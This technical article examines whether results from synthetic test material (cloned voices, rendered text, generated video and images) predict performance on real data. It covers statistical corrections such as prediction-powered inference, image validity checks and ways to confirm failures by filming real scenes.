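A tester who can afford only a few recordings can use them to correct the synthetic results. Suppose a system listens to station announcements and has to report the time. It gets 6% of 2,000 synthetic announcements wrong. People then record another 100 announcements, chosen at random from the same scripts, and the tester also makes a synthetic version of each:

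| Human recording | Synthetic version | Announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 86 |
| Wrong | Right (a missed failure) | 9 |
| Right | Wrong (a false alarm) | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 |

The system fails on 13% of the human recordings and 5% of their synthetic versions, so the synthetic voice lowers the measured failure rate by 8 points. Adding those 8 points to the 6% from the large set gives a corrected estimate of 14%.

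In general, let A be the average score on the N synthetic-only sentences, and let R and S be the average real and synthetic scores on the n paired sentences. Then

estimate = A + (R − S)

A and S both estimate the average synthetic score, so on average they cancel and leave the real score. This works no matter how biased the synthetic voice is. Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the "difference estimator". In machine learning it is called prediction-powered inference.

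The correction removes the bias but doesn't always make the estimate more precise. If r and s are the real and synthetic scores on one sentence, the variance of the estimate is

Var(r − s) / n + Var(s) / N

When N is large, the second term almost disappears. The first can be written out as

(σᵣ² + σₛ² − 2ρσᵣσₛ) / n

where σᵣ and σₛ are the standard deviations of the two scores and ρ is now the ordinary correlation between them. The 100 recordings on their own would have a variance of σᵣ² / n. If the two standard deviations are equal, the correction improves on that only when ρ is above .5. At a correlation of .38, it makes the variance 24% larger, and the tester would do better to ignore the synthetic clips.

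Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the synthetic clips an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = R + λ(A − S)

A weight of 0 uses only the real recordings, and a weight of 1 gives the plain correction. With plentiful synthetic clips, the variance is

(σᵣ² − 2λρσᵣσₛ + λ²σₛ²) / n

which is smallest when λ = ρσᵣ / σₛ. Substituting that value gives

(σᵣ² / n) × (1 − ρ²)

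so the variance falls by the square of the correlation. If synthetic clips are limited, the reduction is ρ² / (1 + n/N) instead.

For the station announcements, ρ is about .46 and the best weight is about .67. The four possible estimates are:

| Method | Estimated failure rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 synthetic clips only | 6.0% | ±1.0 points |
| 100 human recordings only | 13.0% | ±6.6 points |
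| Plain correction | 14.0% | ±6.1 points |
| Weighted correction | 13.7% | ±5.9 points |

The synthetic-only estimate has by far the smallest margin of error, but it is probably wrong by more than half. Its margin accounts only for which sentences the tester happened to use, not for the difference between synthetic and recorded voices. The weighted correction gives a modest improvement, about as much as recording another 25 announcements would.

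The correlations of .38 and .62 in *Synthetic Twins* give an idea of how many fewer recordings a tester could need with better voices. Squaring them gives reductions of about 14% and 38%, so a tester who would otherwise need 100 recordings could use about 86 or 62. These figures are only illustrative, because the study reports rank correlations averaged over several recognisers, while the formula needs the ordinary correlation for the recogniser under test.

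The VoxCPM2 clones could be the best copies for this purpose, although they were only as useful as three recordings on their own. Their error rate was much too low, but the paired recordings correct this bias. A tester who has a hundred real recordings needs a voice that causes errors on the same sentences as real speech, whereas the overall error rate has to be right if there are no recordings to correct it.

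### When the correction fails

Angelopoulos and colleagues state that the weighted method always improves on using real data alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this holds only for large samples. The tester has to estimate the best weight from the same few pairs, and a poor estimate adds error. For scores that follow a normal distribution, the method helps only if the correlation is above

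1 / √(n − 2)

which is .35 for 10 pairs and .14 for 50. Word error rates are far from normally distributed, since many sentences have no errors at all, so this is a rough guide.

Small samples can also make the result look too certain. In an experiment by Mani and colleagues with 20 pairs of protein data, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than they should have. A remedy is to split the pairs in half, choose the weight on one half and apply it to the other, then swap the halves and average the two estimates.

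The method has saved effort in robotics, where real trials are slow. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) paired real attempts at moving objects with simulations of the same set-up. They needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials to get equally tight bounds on the success rate. They also give an example in which the simulation was too unlike reality to help.

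All of these results assume that the paired sentences and the synthetic-only ones come from the same population, so clips from an adaptive search can't be used. The recordings also have to resemble what the system will receive. If volunteers record the announcements in a quiet office, the corrected figure estimates the failure rate in quiet offices, even if the tester adds more synthetic clips.

Recordings from a public benchmark are a risky choice for the real sample. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) examines passages where a benchmark's official transcript contradicts its audio. Some recognisers returned the official wording anyway, which suggests that they had become specialised to the benchmark. Cloned voices of the benchmark's speakers had a similar effect, but many of the recognisers returned the official wording less often when a generic voice read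 the same text. Benchmark recordings would make real speech look easier than it is for such a recogniser, and the correction would carry that error into the final estimate.

### What to disclose

Tuncer and colleagues propose a checklist for anyone who publishes speech recognition results based on synthetic voices. It asks for:

- the TTS program and voices, and whether they are clones of real speakers
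- results on a small set of real recordings from the intended use
- how well the ranking of the recognisers agrees with the real one, with an interval
- the difference in WER for each recogniser, not only the average
- how well the two versions agree on which sentences are hard, and the false-alarm rate
- the worth of the synthetic set in real recordings

A small average difference in WER can hide large errors for individual recognisers. WER on the XTTS clones was only half a point higher than on the recordings on average, but for a typical recogniser it was off by 3.6 points, too high for some and too low for others.

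The other studies suggest that a report should also define its false-alarm rate exactly and give the denominator, since the same count can be 34% of all tests and a much larger share of the failures. It should include the missed failures too, because a synthetic voice that is too easy to recognise can produce few false alarms and still hide most of the real errors. Readers also need to know whether the recogniser was trained on speech from the same TTS program, whether the scripts left out hesitations, and how the tester chose the real recordings. If the published figure is corrected, the report should give the number of pairs, the weight and the uncorrected synthetic result, so that readers can see how much of the estimate comes from human speech.

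## How well do results on rendered text and generated video carry over to real material?

False alarms and missed failures are harder to count with pictures than with speech. A volunteer can read aloud the same sentence a TTS program spoke, but filming the exact scene a script rendered takes much more work. Many studies therefore compare real and generated material that differ in more than realism, which makes the results easy to misread.

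### Rendered questions and real documents

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave seven models questions from seven benchmarks in up to five forms:

- typed text
- a picture containing the question and the instructions
- a picture of the question with typed instructions
- a picture that the model had to transcribe and answer in one step
- a picture that the model transcribed first, before answering from its own transcript

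Five of the benchmarks used pictures of plain black text on a white background. The other two used real pages from scientific papers and Wikipedia.

Qwen3-VL-8B answered 93.6% of school maths problems correctly when they were given as text, but only 30.7% when they were given as images. On questions about scientific papers, its score rose from 53.3% with text to 70.8% with images of the pages. One possible explanation is that the model reads real pages well and artificial ones badly.

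But the model could read the artificial pictures. When it transcribed the maths problems and then answered from its transcript, it scored 94.8%. The difference was in how much working it wrote down. Its answers averaged 618 characters for typed questions and 32 for pictures, where it mostly skipped the calculation. After Sun and colleagues trained it on its own typed-text solutions paired with pictures, its picture score rose to 92.7%. A tester who scored only the final answers might have reported an OCR fault that didn't exist. Shortened reasoning may also explain part of the gap Liu and colleagues found in VISTA-Bench between typed questions and questions shown as pictures.

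Sun and colleagues think models do well on real papers because the pages resemble documents in their training data. They also rendered the text of the same papers artificially, which allows a fairer comparison. The table shows accuracy when the pictures contained both the paper and the instructions.

| Model | Typed text | Real pages | Rendered pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.4% | 75.2% | 74.4% |
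| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 43.2% | 75.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.6% | 65.8% | 65.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 48.1% | 55.3% | 63.0% |

Three models did almost equally well on real and rendered pages, and the fourth did better on the rendered ones, so the pages' natural look can't explain most of the improvement over typed text. With typed instructions, however, three models did 4 to 5 points better on real pages, and InternVL3-8B did 23 points better. Some of that difference may come from figures and tables, which a rendering of the text alone would leave out.

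Fonts are a clearer reason why synthetic tests can overstate failure rates. Sun and colleagues tried a default font, inverted colours, a monospaced font and a font that imitates handwriting. The choice of font changed accuracy by up to 47 percentage points, and the handwriting font lowered it the most. A fuzzer that picks fonts at random from a large collection will use decorative ones far more often than airport signs do, so its failure rate will be too high. To estimate the failure rate on real signs, the tester can use the mix of fonts found in a sample of them.

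### From moving shapes to real footage

Generated video can also reveal weaknesses that matter in real footage. In *Learning Transferable Temporal Primitives for Video Reasoning via Synthetic Videos*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) show Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, misdescribing the path of a simple geometric shape and making a similar mistake about the direction of movement in a natural video. The paper gives one example of each mistake, so it doesn't show how often the two occur together.

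Jiang and colleagues' training experiment, SynRL, is stronger evidence. A Python script drew videos of shapes that moved, collided, turned or changed speed, along with longer puzzles such as shell games, in which the viewer must track hidden objects. The script's log supplied the correct answers. The researchers first trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 6,700 generated examples with worked reasoning and 1,000 real clips with plain answers. They then used reinforcement learning on about 7,000 more generated questions.

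On RexTime, a benchmark of questions about when events happen in real videos, the share of answers that overlapped the true interval by at least 0.3 rose from 26.2% to 38.8%. Scores on general video benchmarks rose much less, for example from 60.9% to 62.0% on Video-MME. Training on generated material alone, without the 1,000 real clips, raised the average on complex reasoning from 35.5% to 39.2%, slightly more than training on the mixture did.

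In a further experiment, the model's gains depended on which skills it practised. Training on direction, speed and paths improved a test of moving objects by 4.2 points and a test of actions by 1.1, while training on hidden states and sequences improved the same tests by 1.1 and 4.3 points. This suggests that the model learned more than a better way of laying out its answers, which it could have picked up from the timestamps in the worked examples. Better layout alone would probably have helped both tests about equally, whichever examples the model practised on.

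Successful transfer therefore supports the idea that generated and real videos call on some of the same skills. It doesn't show that the failure rate on generated clips is right. Suppose a model had these error rates:

| | Generated clips | Real footage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 15% |
| After training | 5% | 12% |

Both rates fall after training, so the skill transfers. But the rate on the generated test is four times the rate on real material before training, and less than half of it afterwards. The underestimate after training resembles the result for the speech recogniser that Goodarzi and colleagues trained on cloned children's voices. To check whether a rate measured on generated clips holds for real ones, the tester has to ask the model the same questions about matched clips of both kinds. In OMD-Bench, for example, scores on the real and generated sets differed by less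 than two points, but the subjects were easily recognised ones such as dogs and pianos, not small signs or fast motion.

### When the generated image is wrong

Some false alarms occur because the generated picture no longer shows what the answer key says, however realistic it looks. Researchers have studied this most closely with image classifiers. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the labels the classifier uses. A valid image can be unrealistic. It can also have the wrong label, for example if a generator alters a 5 until it looks like a 1 but keeps the label 5.

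Riccio and Tonella ran five generators on handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and everyday photographs, then asked 220 people to label images that had each caused an apparent misclassification. People judged 90% of the house numbers from one generator, Sinvad, to be valid, but only 9% of those valid images still showed the original digit. In most of the others, the classifier may have been right to change its answer.

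In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024), Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer generators and 364 people. The table shows their results for a diffusion model, the type behind many current image generators, at the stronger of two levels of alteration. Two people judged each image.

| Original images | Apparent failures | Both people found it valid | Valid and still the original class |
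|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| House numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| Small photos of animals and vehicles | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Teddy bears | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| Pizzas | 73 | 73 | 63 |

Only 4 of the 95 apparent failures on house numbers were clearly classifier errors, compared with 63 of 73 on pizzas. A small change can turn one digit into another, but it usually doesn't turn a pizza into something else. Generated lettering in video has the same problem, which is another reason to draw test text with a font.

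Checking a random sample of a generator's output can badly understate how common faulty samples are among a model's failures. In tests of *DILLEMA* (2025), a tool that generates altered versions of images, people correctly classified 99.7% of 300 randomly chosen images. Among 100 images that the classifier had got wrong, they considered only 82.7% valid. Faulty images are more likely to cause errors, so they are overrepresented among the failures. CounterVid's reviewers found faulty samples in a general sample of the test set, and the share could well be higher among clips that a model fails. Testers should therefore inspect the failures directly.

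Automatic checks can reduce this work but not eliminate it. Riccio and Tonella tested two programs that learn to compress and reconstruct the classifier's training images, and reject any new image that they reconstruct badly. Their verdicts matched people's 78% of the time. The programs make mistakes because they measure resemblance to the training data. One of them accepted only 1% of a set of black-and-white house numbers, although people judged 61% valid. Both accepted all of Sinvad's everyday photographs, although people judged only 60% valid. A similar program trained on station footage would probably reject the plain grey gate clip, which anyone can read, and accept a realistic concourse clip in which the 14 had become a 19.

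Keeping the generator closer to typical images also helps. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), the share of failure-causing handwritten digits that people accepted as valid rose from 44% to 80% with a moderate restriction, then fell to 68% with a tighter one. The samples were small, with 25 images for the unrestricted version. Restricting the generator can also exclude unusual but valid images, which are often the ones a tester wants.

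A sensible compromise is to let software sort the images and have people judge the doubtful ones. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) combined several measures of image similarity with labels that people supplied as the program learned. Its average accuracy was at least 12.9% better than that of the methods it was compared with. People should also have an "unsure" option, as in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026), because an image that people can't identify is weak evidence against a model.

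### Different images, similar errors

Valid generated images may still differ from photographs in ways a neural network can detect. In *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) tested how much this matters. They had a vision-language model describe 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears, then gave the descriptions to four current image generators, which produced 32,200 counterparts. A network trained to tell the real images from the generated ones did so almost perfectly.

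They then trained 90 network designs on generated images alone and tested them on both generated images and photographs. Designs that made more errors on generated images also tended to make more errors on photographs. For the best of the four generators, r² was 0.92, meaning that a straight line accounted for 92% of the variation in error on photographs. So a synthetic test can be useful even when its images are detectably different from real ones.

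As with the cloned voices, errors on synthetic and real material can correlate well and still differ greatly in size. The networks were also trained only on generated images, whereas most products are trained mainly on real ones. A strong correlation across 90 varied designs doesn't mean the test can rank two good designs that differ by a point.

As a counterexample, Odunlami and colleagues also trained a network on correctly labelled generated images and wrongly labelled photographs. Its error rate was 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. They say ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a network, but it proves that a good synthetic score can't guarantee a good real one, however many generated images the tester uses. The ordinary networks suggest that the synthetic score is usually informative, which is a reason to use synthetic tests for early comparisons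 and to check the final choice on real material.

### What a plain clip leaves out

The gate clip has even light, a fixed camera and one sign that nothing blocks. A system can read it every time and still fail in a station, for several reasons:

- A reflection can wash out one digit and leave the others clear. A single contrast ratio for the whole sign doesn't describe this.
- Camera movement smears the letters by its speed multiplied by the exposure time. If the picture moves at 600 pixels per second and each exposure lasts 1/50 of a second, the smear is 12 pixels long, roughly twice the width of a stroke in the gate sign.
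- A passer-by who hides the first digit turns "GATE 14" into "GATE 4", a plausible answer that the system has no obvious reason to doubt.
- A real concourse also shows flight numbers, times and other gates. The plain clip has one number on screen, so a system that reports any number it sees will pass.

Document readers can make far more errors on photographed pages than on the original digital files. In *DocPTBench* (2025), a reader called Dolphin had an error score of 20.5 on digital English pages and 57.5 on photographs of them. Flattening the photographed pages with software lowered the score to 27.3. This removed about four-fifths of the increase, so a tester could reproduce much of the effect by adding tilt and bending to the generator.

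Combinations are harder to cover, since ten such conditions form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) narrows the choice by grouping distortions that share a cause. Its setting for a phone in low light favours sensor noise, shadows or glare, and poor focus. A tester could similarly define "walking through a station" as camera shake, a partly blocked view and changing light. This makes likely combinations come up more often, but it can't include a condition nobody has thought of.

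Making the synthetic images more realistic is another partial remedy. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, start with a driving simulator that produces a map labeling each pixel as road, car, building and so on. A GAN then turns the map into a realistic image of a European street, and the map still provides the correct labels. They warn that the generated image may not match the map, so adding realism can introduce new false alarms. Using this method on a frame that contains text would be especially risky.

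Many simulators also don't produce the map of correct answers that a test needs. In *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, Attaoui and Pastore (2025) guided the search with substitutes for these answers, including metamorphic relations, such as whether the output stays consistent when the image is flipped. On images of Mars, this search found failures about as severe as those found by a search that used the correct answers.

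### Reproducing failures with a camera

The most direct way to check whether a synthetic failure carries over to real material is to film the same scene. Suppose a search finds that a system fails to read a gate number when the letters are 20 pixels high and visible for half a second. The tester prints the sign, films it from a distance that gives the same letter height, and uncovers it for half a second. The tester also films an easy version, closer and for two seconds. If the system fails on the easy version too, the cause is probably something in the footage other than letter height or viewing time. Several takes with different numbers reduce the chance that the result depends on which frames the system samples.

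*Real5-OmniDocBench* (2026) contains physical captures of every page of a digital document benchmark in five conditions, including bent paper, uneven light and a tilted camera. Each of the 6,775 images has a known digital original, so it is easy to find pages that a model reads correctly in one form and wrongly in the other. *MDPBench* (2026) uses pages that were printed or displayed on screens, each photographed twice indoors and once outdoors. For video tests, displaying a clip on a screen is quicker than printing signs, but filming the screen can add moiré, a wavy interference pattern that most real signs don't have.

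Each pair of clips points to a next step:

| Generated clip | Filmed clip | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Report the fault and keep both clips for future tests |
| Fails | Passes | Compare letter size, contrast and timing in the two files, and film again if they differ |
| Passes | Fails | Look for a condition that the generator lacks |

If the measurements match and the filmed clip still passes after several takes, the failure on the generated clip is probably a false alarm. When a scene is hard to stage, existing footage can replace filming if someone writes down what it shows before running the system. These pairs can't be used for the statistical correction applied to speech, because the tester chose them from cases where the system had failed.

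Testers should also use failures on real material to improve the generator. For example, when a customer reports that the system missed a number on a shiny sign, the tester adds a bright patch to the generator, with settings for its size, strength and position. The patch is useful if the system makes the same error with it but not without it. The tester keeps the original recording in the test set because the patch may imitate only part of what went wrong.

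These reports also give a rough measure of what the generator misses. If a team investigates 40 failures from real use and the existing settings can reproduce 12 of them, the generator could not have revealed the other 28, or 70%. The true share may be higher or lower, because users tend to report the errors they notice, and they may not notice a wrong gate number in a fluent summary.

### Claims that need no realism

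Some faults are valid findings even if the test clip doesn't resemble real material. If a person can read "GATE 14" in the decoded frame and the OCR component returns "GATE 74", the component has misread legible text. If a valid file crashes the decoder, or the system accepts 33 frames when the limit is 32, the developers need to fix the fault even if no customer has ever uploaded such a file. A system that describes an impact sound in a silent video of a fall has invented the sound, whether the video is real or generated.

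One confirmed example is enough to establish each of these faults. Plain clips are often better than realistic ones for finding them, because they contain fewer details that could make the correct answer disputable. Whether a system reads 98% of station signs, however, depends on the signs, cameras and crowds it will encounter in use.
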